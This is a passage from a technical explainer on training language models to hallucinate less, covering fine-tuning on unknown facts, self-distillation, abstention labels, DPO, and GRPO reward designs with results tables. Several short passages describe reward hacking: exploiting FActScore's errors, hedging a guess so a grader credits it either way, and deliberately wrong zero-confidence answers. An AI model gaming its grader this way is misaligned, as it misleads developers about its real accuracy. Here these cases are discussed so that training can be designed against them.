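The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, at a stage when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had learned them all, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Across all the training sets, a simple linear formula fitted the results well:

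accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known − 8.3 × unknown

Here "known" and "unknown" are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has fitted, each divided by the size of the training set. Accuracy is about 0.8 points lower for each additional tenth of the set made up of unknown facts the model has fitted. The pattern also held, with smaller coefficients, for seven kinds of question absent from training, so learning where obscure places are can worsen answers about who founded a company.

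Much of the lost accuracy was on facts the model had known well. When trained only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs.

A developer can avoid most of this by stopping training early, which here meant after 5 to 10 epochs, or by removing the unknown facts. Removing them made almost no difference when training stopped early, because the models had hardly begun to learn those facts. Early stopping is harder when the training data covers many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. Filtering can also remove too much. Models trained only on highly known facts reached 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for those trained on maybe-known facts. The experiment used one model and short answers, so we can't infer from it how well filtering works for long texts.

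### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in open models and looked for its cause. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They trained their main model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained the model only on known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

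They considered three explanations. The model might learn to answer regardless of what facts it has stored. It might run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or training on a new fact might disturb old facts that have similar internal representations.

To separate these explanations, the team invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording, possible answers and training settings were the same for both types, and the number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million. A habit of answering should do the same damage with either type of name, while a lack of room should do more damage with both types as the number of facts grows.

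The model learned all the new facts in every condition, but training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on the held-out facts by 39 points, whereas the codes never lowered it by more than 4 points. Changing the answers made little difference. When the team replaced the countries with invented or coded ones, accuracy still fell by about 40 points with name-like places and 4 with codes.

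The team also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with fragments of code. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, to measure how closely the model's representations of each type of name resembled those of real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts for each type of name.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
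|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified picture of a model's memory. Each stored fact links a key, the vector k that represents the place, to an answer vector u, the direction in the model's output that favours a country. Suppose a training step teaches the model that a new place j is in country a. The score of any country y as the answer for an old place h then changes by approximately

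η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The term in square brackets is usually largest when y is the new answer, a.
- k_j · k_h is the dot product of the two keys, which measures their overlap.

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan, because the two keys overlap. After enough such steps, Greece may overtake Italy. A coded place has a smaller effect because its key overlaps less with Milan's. This account predicts which names do more damage, but not how much. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that the answers a model learns from new facts become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

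These experiments are strong evidence against habit as the main cause of forgetting. They don't show how a model responds to questions it could never answer, where Kang and colleagues found blind guessing. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can cause both forgetting and blind guessing, which need different remedies.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues' remedy for forgetting is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model limits how far its predictions can shift. It has three steps:

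1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the format of the task.
2. Save a copy with fixed weights, called the teacher.
3. Continue training the model, now called the student, on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions.

The loss in the third step is

loss = task loss + λτ² × average of Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

- The task loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the training text.
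- p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. The sum runs over the vocabulary and the average over the positions in the text. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.
- τ is a temperature that divides the models' raw scores before they become probabilities. The team used 0.5, which concentrates the penalty on the teacher's most probable tokens.
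- λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, the model learned new facts about as fast as usual. A value of 1.5 protected old facts better but slowed learning.

If the goal is only to teach a format or style, a simpler option is to freeze some of the weights so the model can hardly learn new facts. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The table compares these methods on the same data. It includes LoRA, a popular method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

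| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention blocks only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation reduced new learning by about one point but preserved almost 13 points of old knowledge. LoRA, the best of several methods that limit changes to the weights, preserved only about 5 points. Limiting changes to the predictions seems to work better because a small change in the weights can still alter an answer. The penalty also worked without covering most of the vocabulary. In the experiment with invented names, applying it to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

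The results for self-distillation held up in two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both kept about 95% of the held-out facts, compared with about 85% after standard training. Freezing was less dependable, because training the whole attention block still caused forgetting, so the team had to restrict training to a single weight matrix within it.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 general instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts started at 82% and ended at 79.5% with standard training, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. A language model used to judge the quality of the replies rated self-distillation about as highly as standard training and attention-only training slightly lower. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled tests, partly because the factual test had only 229 questions,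 so self-distillation's lead over standard training comes to 13 questions. Standard training also reached 86.9% after its third epoch, higher than the final score of either alternative, so stopping there would also have preserved factual accuracy.

### Teaching a model to abstain

Self-distillation preserves what a model knows, but does nothing about facts it never learned. For those, developers can use the unknown examples to teach abstention:

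1. Put each training question to the model many times.
2. Mark the questions that it never answers correctly.
3. Replace their example answers with "I don't know", and keep the correct answers for the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

Kang and colleagues tested whether it matters which questions are labeled "I don't know". They sampled 12 answers to each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and compared three versions of the training data. The model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained with "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions increasingly abstained instead. The third version put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and the model trained on it abstained no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The labels therefore have to match the gaps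 in each model's knowledge, and a list made for one model may not suit another.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known version of this method in *R-Tuning*. In the paper's main version, the model answers each training question once. The researchers keep the correct answer in every example and add "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. This still trains the model on unknown facts, but only for one epoch, which Gekhman and colleagues would expect to do little harm. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the procedure as widely adopted, but with "I don't know" as the target.

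A variant, R-Tuning-U, finds the uncertain questions without using correct answers. It samples ten answers per question and calculates their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples that give a particular answer. The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers are identical, to 2.3, when all ten are different. R-Tuning-U then assigns "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the highest entropy.

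Teaching a model to abstain also makes it give fewer correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues tried the "I don't know" labels on their training set of half known and half unknown facts. They report accuracy only for the questions the model answered, where it rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so its accuracy over all questions was 0.618 × 58.7%, or 36.3%.

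| Labels on unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | −14 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 14 |

Per hundred questions, the model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer correct ones, a loss of roughly one in six of its correct answers. This is a good trade if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

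The relabelling rule affects how cautious the model becomes. Gekhman and colleagues relabelled only questions for which none of the model's 170 answers was right. A rule based on a single greedy answer, as in R-Tuning, also marks all weakly known facts and some maybe-known ones as uncertain. A developer who wants the model to answer only above, say, 75% confidence could relabel every question on which fewer than 75% of the sampled answers are right.

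R-Tuning transfers unevenly to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues scored their models by average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, R-Tuning scored 93 to 94 out of 100 in subjects covered by the training data, but only 69 to 77 in others. In the new subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 13 points higher with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA-7B scored more than 3 points lower. Scores may have dropped in the new subjects partly because the questions were harder, as average precision also depends on how many answers are correct. On a second benchmark, the two larger models scored higher in the new subjects than in the old ones.

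The R-Tuning models also refused 87% to 99% of questions with false premises or invented concepts, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

A model can also know every relevant fact and still give the wrong answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one of them out. When asked to choose between the two names, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models were wrong between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Testing facts one at a time would therefore mark them all as known, and relabelling would not fix this kind of error.

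### Training on pairs of answers

When a model can correctly state only half the details in a biography, "I don't know" is a poor training label. A better example would include those details and omit the rest, but writing thousands of such texts for a particular model is expensive. In preference training, the model generates the texts, and the developer only has to determine which of two is more accurate.

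Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) automated this comparison in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people from Llama 1 7B and had GPT-3.5 split each text into separate claims. They then scored the texts in two ways. The first used FActScore, a tool that calculates the share of claims supported by Wikipedia. The second needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer, on the assumption that a model's answers are more likely to be correct when they are consistent.

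Ten biographies form 45 pairs, and in each pair the text with the higher score became the preferred one. The team then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Standard reinforcement learning from preferences first trains a separate model to predict rewards, but DPO learns from the pairs directly. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

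loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)])

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability from a fixed copy of the model made before this stage.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β controls how strongly training holds the model to the fixed copy.

At the start the two models are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so the model can also lower it by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one more likely.

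Tian and colleagues' method reduced the share of false claims by 58% in biographies and by 40% in answers to medical questions, compared with Llama 2 Chat of the same size, which Meta had trained on human preferences. They also used FActScore to evaluate the results, so a model that had learned to exploit the tool's mistakes would appear more accurate than it was.

### Truer claims or fewer claims

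The share of true claims in a text can rise even when the number of true claims falls, so one has to count both the true and the false claims. For example, if a biography with 10 true and 10 false claims loses 5 true and 8 false ones, the share of true claims rises from 50% to 71%, but the reader learns half as much.

Tian and colleagues did so and found that, in both tasks, training on the pairs scored against Wikipedia produced more true claims and fewer false ones than supervised fine-tuning. No other method they tested achieved this in both tasks, though the version without a reference text came close.

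In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) counted claims in biographies written by Llama 2 7B and tested whether more accurate training texts help. Some of their training examples came from the same model with access to retrieved documents, which made its biographies considerably more accurate.

| Model or training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4 | 22.0 |
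| Base model with retrieved documents | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised, on the model's own texts | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised, on texts written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own texts ranked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, texts written with documents preferred to own texts | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Ranking the model's own texts added two true claims and removed about one false claim compared with supervised training on its own texts. The total number of claims rose slightly, so the improvement came from a larger share of the claims being true. The improvement was small, and more than half the claims were still false. Training the model to prefer texts written with documents did much worse, even though those texts were more accurate. As in training on unknown facts, the model learned to produce the same kind of detail without the documents that supported it, and its false claims rose to almost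 35 per biography.

Lin and colleagues' full method, FLAME, extends this to general assistants. The model first sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig that goes to the moon. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from its own answers to the factual instructions and human answers to the others. The DPO stage combines pairs ranked by general quality with pairs ranked by accuracy. With Llama 2 70B, the FActScore for biographies was 5.6 points higher than after standard training. On general instructions, a language model judge preferred FLAME's replies 51.2% of the time, so they were about as helpful as before. Lin and colleagues also noticed that the model gave less detail on unfamiliar subjects, which may explain part of the gain in FActScore.

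Kang and colleagues found the same mixture when they trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring the claims. A scoring model trained on texts by GPT-3.5 gave high scores to unfamiliar claims whether or not they were true. Training it on labelled samples of Llama 2's own output largely prevented this, because the unfamiliar claims in those samples were mostly false. With this scoring model, the share of true claims rose from 47% after supervised fine-tuning to 64% in biographies, and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. The number of true claims stayed the same or increased, while the number of false ones fell sharply. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised model named a town, two characters and the actresses who played them. The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote only that the film was about two elderly sisters living together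 in Maine.

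## Rewarding a model for admitting it does not know

An "I don't know" label marks a question the model couldn't answer when tested, but training then changes the model. Reinforcement learning doesn't need fixed labels, because a grader scores the model's current answers. The developer mainly has to decide how many points each kind of answer earns. Mathematics and programming tasks usually give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which rewards guessing, as accuracy benchmarks do.

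### Comparing answers to the same question

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has four steps:

1. The current model answers the same question several times, for example eight.
2. A grader, either a simple program or another language model, gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how well the answer did compared with the rest of its group.
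4. Training makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more probable and those of answers with negative advantages less probable.

The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

To keep each step small, the algorithm gives no further credit once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. Many developers also add a KL penalty for departing from a fixed copy of the model, as in self-distillation. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

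*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used GRPO with a ternary reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a binary reward, which gives abstentions the same −1 as wrong answers.

Suppose a model gives four responses to a question, one abstention and three wrong answers. The ternary rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −1. Their mean is −0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the abstention has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. The binary reward is −1 for all four responses, so every advantage is zero and training does not favour the abstention.

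On an easier question, the model might give two correct answers, one abstention and one error. The table shows the advantages for both groups.

| Group | Response | Advantage, ternary reward | Advantage, binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | Abstention | +1.73 | 0 |
| Hard question | Each of three errors | −0.58 | 0 |
| Easier question | Each of two correct answers | +0.90 | +1 |
| Easier question | Abstention | −0.30 | −1 |
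| Easier question | Error | −1.51 | −1 |

With the ternary reward, training encourages abstention on the hard question and discourages it on the easier one. An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, which matches the 50% confidence threshold for a penalty of L = 1. The binary reward never encourages abstention and discourages it on the easier question, so abstentions gradually disappear.

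### What the ternary reward achieved

Wei and his co-authors trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages for each. They tested the models on CRAG, on NaturalQuestions (NQ), which consists of real search queries, and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents. Their "hallucination rate" is the error rate, and their "truthfulness score" is the net score.

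The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B. R-Tuning here means supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the target answer to every question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Supervised, correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
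| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without documents, the ternary reward removed more than half of the errors, while the model gave about one fewer correct answer per hundred questions. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning increased errors, as one would expect from training on answers the model doesn't know. The error rate rose to 75.2%, partly because the model stopped abstaining.

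When the model was given documents, the ternary reward also improved accuracy. On CRAG, errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Reinforcement learning can make correct answers more frequent if the model already produces them sometimes, and the documents contain answers that it would otherwise lack. The binary reward raised accuracy on CRAG further, to 60.3%, but left the error rate at 39.5%. Per hundred questions, the ternary reward therefore led to about 4 fewer correct answers than the binary reward, but 20 fewer wrong ones.

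The model trained with the ternary reward mostly abstained when it should have. It abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly and got the rest wrong, whereas the binary version got nearly all of them wrong. On MuSiQue without documents, however, the ternary-reward model answered 16.0% of questions incorrectly and only 8.2% correctly, so it would have had a higher net score if it had abstained on every question.

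Wei and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO, which learns from answers collected in advance. On the same four benchmarks with documents, DPO left 51.1% of answers wrong. Collecting new pairs of answers and repeating the process lowered the error rate to 31.7% after three rounds, but it rose to 42.8% after the fourth. GRPO's error rate was 18.8%, probably because it always learns from the answers the model currently gives.

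Larger models gained less because they made fewer errors to begin with. On CRAG, the error rate fell from 45.4% to 16.2% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 27.1% to 18.2% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Llama 3.3 70B's error rate across the four benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 had a higher error rate, 28.3%, but it answered many more questions correctly and had a higher net score.

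The low error rate on CRAG doesn't seem to come from exploiting the grader's mistakes, since it was between 18% and 20% when two other models graded the answers. The choice of grader mattered much more during training. When the team replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule for checking answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and answered none correctly. Such a rule can reject a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference. Abstaining then earns a higher reward than answering, even when the model knows the answer.

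### How much an abstention should earn

The reward for abstaining sets the confidence a model needs before it should answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, then answering pays when the probability of being correct is above

(1 + r)/2

The threshold is therefore 25% for a reward of −0.5, 50% for a reward of 0 and 75% for a reward of 0.5. Wei's team tried all three rewards on CRAG with documents. The last two columns of the table show scores for the same results with different penalties for a wrong answer.

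| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Net score (L = 1) | Score with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 35 | 3 |

The team concluded that a neutral reward of 0 works best, but this follows partly from their choice of score. The net score has a threshold of 50%, the same as the neutral reward. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold is 75% and the reward of 0.5 scores higher. A developer should therefore decide how harmful an error is before choosing the reward.

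Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested four values on two smaller models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
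| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The first row matches the formula. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a threshold of 25%, guessing never lowers the score on average, and neither model abstained. In the last row, Qwen still answered more than half of the questions and got about 82% of those right, while Granite abstained on every question.

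Granite lost very little reward by abstaining on every question. This earned 0.30 points per question, while the more selective behaviour it had learned with an abstention reward of 0 would have earned 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3, or about 0.32. When a model can identify only a few questions that it will probably get right, answering them earns barely more reward than abstaining on everything. The test set had only about 100 questions, so gaps of a few percentage points in the table could be due to chance, but the difference between 41% and 100% abstention is far too large for that.

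The opposite problem appeared on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems with open-ended answers. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of these, so its groups almost never contained an abstention that GRPO could reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained. Errors fell from 54% to 34% only because the model solved more problems.

Jha and colleagues therefore first used supervised fine-tuning on data in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". Kang and colleagues found that random labels don't teach a model which questions it can't answer, but the labels do produce abstentions that reinforcement learning can then reward or penalize. On MATH, this version gave 35% correct answers, 26% wrong ones and 39% abstentions. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers per hundred problems but also 31 fewer correct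 ones, so it would be better only if the penalty for an error were almost four times the reward for a correct answer.

### When abstention takes over

Once Granite abstained on every question, GRPO could not train it to answer again. All eight responses in each group received the same reward of 0.3, so their advantages were zero. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and traces it to the start of training.

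They sampled eight responses to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B before any reinforcement learning. Among the groups that could influence abstention, those containing only errors and abstentions were by far the most common. In such a group, abstentions always have a positive advantage. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help, because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one abstention and three errors that each earn −1, the abstention's advantage is +1.73 whether it earns 0 or −0.9.

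The ternary reward can reinforce abstention even when the group contains a correct answer. In a group of eight with one correct answer, one abstention and six errors, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.33, but the abstention also has a positive advantage of +0.90. Because "I don't know" is the same response to every question, learning to abstain on one question probably carries over to others more easily than learning a correct answer does. Abstention can then spread to questions the model could have learned to answer.

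When Gao's team trained Llama 3.1 8B on NQ with the ternary reward, accuracy dropped early in training while abstention rose. The effect was strongest with the smallest batch size, 64, where the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. Wei's team had trained the same model without such a collapse, but they used different questions and had the model write out its reasoning before each answer. The risk of collapse with the ternary reward therefore depends on the training set-up.

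#### Letting the reward follow the model's knowledge

Wei's team had also tried giving +1 for abstentions on questions that the original model had never answered correctly in 256 attempts. This didn't improve on the plain ternary reward, and they suspect the reason is that the list was fixed while the model's abilities changed. KARL updates this judgement at every step, using the eight responses that GRPO samples anyway:

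- If at least one response is correct, the question counts as solvable. Correct answers earn +1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1.
- If no response is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1.

This reward favours answering at much lower confidence than the ternary reward does. Suppose each attempt at a question has a probability p of being correct, and the other seven responses in the group are all attempts. Abstaining then earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − p)⁷. This is greater than p only when p is below about 20%. But if most of the other responses are abstentions, the group is less likely to contain a correct answer, and abstaining is the better choice at higher values of p too. The reward can therefore still reinforce a drift towards abstention once it has started.

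KARL addresses this by training in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the new reward and the other half use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On the binary half, groups with only errors and abstentions have no effect, so the model can become better at answering before it learns when to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

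The table shows the results on NQ without documents.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong | Net score | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct / wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7% / 55.3% | −17 | 23.0% / 44.5% | −22 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% / 43.7% | 13 | 37.0% / 63.0% | −26 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% / 11.5% | 23 | 11.9% / 5.1% | 7 |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% | 26 | 26.3% / 24.2% | 2 |

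With both models, KARL made far fewer errors than the original model and also answered more questions correctly, which the ternary reward did not manage here. But it made more errors than the ternary reward, especially with Qwen, where the error rate was almost five times as high. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score:

(share answered) × (1 − error rate) + (share abstained) × accuracy

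For Qwen on NQ, KARL has a reliability score of 51 and the ternary reward has 26, although the ternary reward has the higher net score. The reliability score multiplies abstentions by accuracy, so abstentions add little when a model answers few questions correctly. KARL is the better choice when correct answers matter about as much as errors, or more. If errors matter much more, the ternary reward can be better, as long as training doesn't collapse.

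KARL's lead was clearer on three sets of questions that weren't part of its training. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Llama answered 57.7% of questions correctly and 9.5% incorrectly with KARL, compared with 39.0% and 4.0% with the ternary reward. The ternary reward also lowered Llama's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL lowered it to 62.5%.

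Further experiments on Llama support the explanation of the trap. When the first stage used the new reward on every question, the model ended up abstaining on 50% of NQ questions, and accuracy was only 36.0%. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage could not restore abstentions because no sampled response contained one to reward.

The number of samples matters too. With four responses per question instead of eight, accuracy fell to 32.2%. If the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, it has a 41% chance of giving no correct answer in four attempts, but a 17% chance in eight. With four attempts, training therefore treats many more solvable questions as unknown.

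The training data must also contain enough questions that the model can't answer. After training on questions that it had originally answered correctly about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the NQ test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

Gao's team noticed another way for a model to earn undeserved reward. If a single grading model labels each response as correct, wrong or an abstention, the trained model learns to combine a guess with an expression of doubt. The grader counts such an ambiguous response as correct if the guess is right and as an abstention if it is wrong. The team therefore first searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know", counted any match as an abstention and sent only the remaining responses to the grader.

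### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward for abstaining builds one threshold into the model, but a doctor and a quiz player may want different ones. If the model instead gives a confidence with each answer, users can set their own threshold afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a reward based on the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. The full reward is

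reward = c − (q − c)²

- c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 60%, its reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. The average falls to 0.27 if the model states a confidence of 90%, and to 0.20 if it states 100%.

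In general, if the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the real probability. The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the reward encourages accuracy as well as honesty.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would earn −0.24 on average. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. Damani's team points out that some earlier methods reward only calibration and so can be exploited this way.

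The logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, fails for a similar reason, even with the extra point for a correct answer. It would add log q to the reward when the answer is right and log(1 − q) when it is wrong. For the 60% answer, reporting 60% confidence would then earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

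Damani's team trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, but often removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it, to make the model uncertain. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten confidence bands, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

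| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other six sets, which included trivia, science and mathematics, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training, while the new one halved the original error. The remaining error of 0.21 is still large, since confidence and accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

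The model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When the team removed this analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to write the same kind of analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. Removing the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, which may matter more to some users than the remaining calibration error.

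This model always answers, so its error rate on HotpotQA was still almost 38%. Withholding its low-confidence answers would also remove many correct ones, because its stated confidence is far from perfect at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.69, much better than the 0.50 (chance level) for the ordinary reward.

### Rewards for long answers

A reward for long answers has to account for both what the model includes and what it omits. In the Meta paper *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) first measured how accurately existing reasoning models answer six sets of open-ended questions. The share of true claims was 45% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3, a similar model not trained to reason. It was 38% for QwQ 32B and 51% for its non-reasoning counterpart. The team suspects that developers had rewarded the reasoning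 models mainly for solving mathematics and coding problems.

The researchers scored long answers with VeriScore, which works like FActScore but checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. The original version took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training. They reduced this to less than five seconds by running many checks at once on 32 high-end GPUs. A reward computed from the model's internal representations would not need a search.

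Their reward for an answer in the right format has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

- F is the number of true claims and T the total number of claims.
- λ sets the weight given to detail.
- B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. μ sets its weight.

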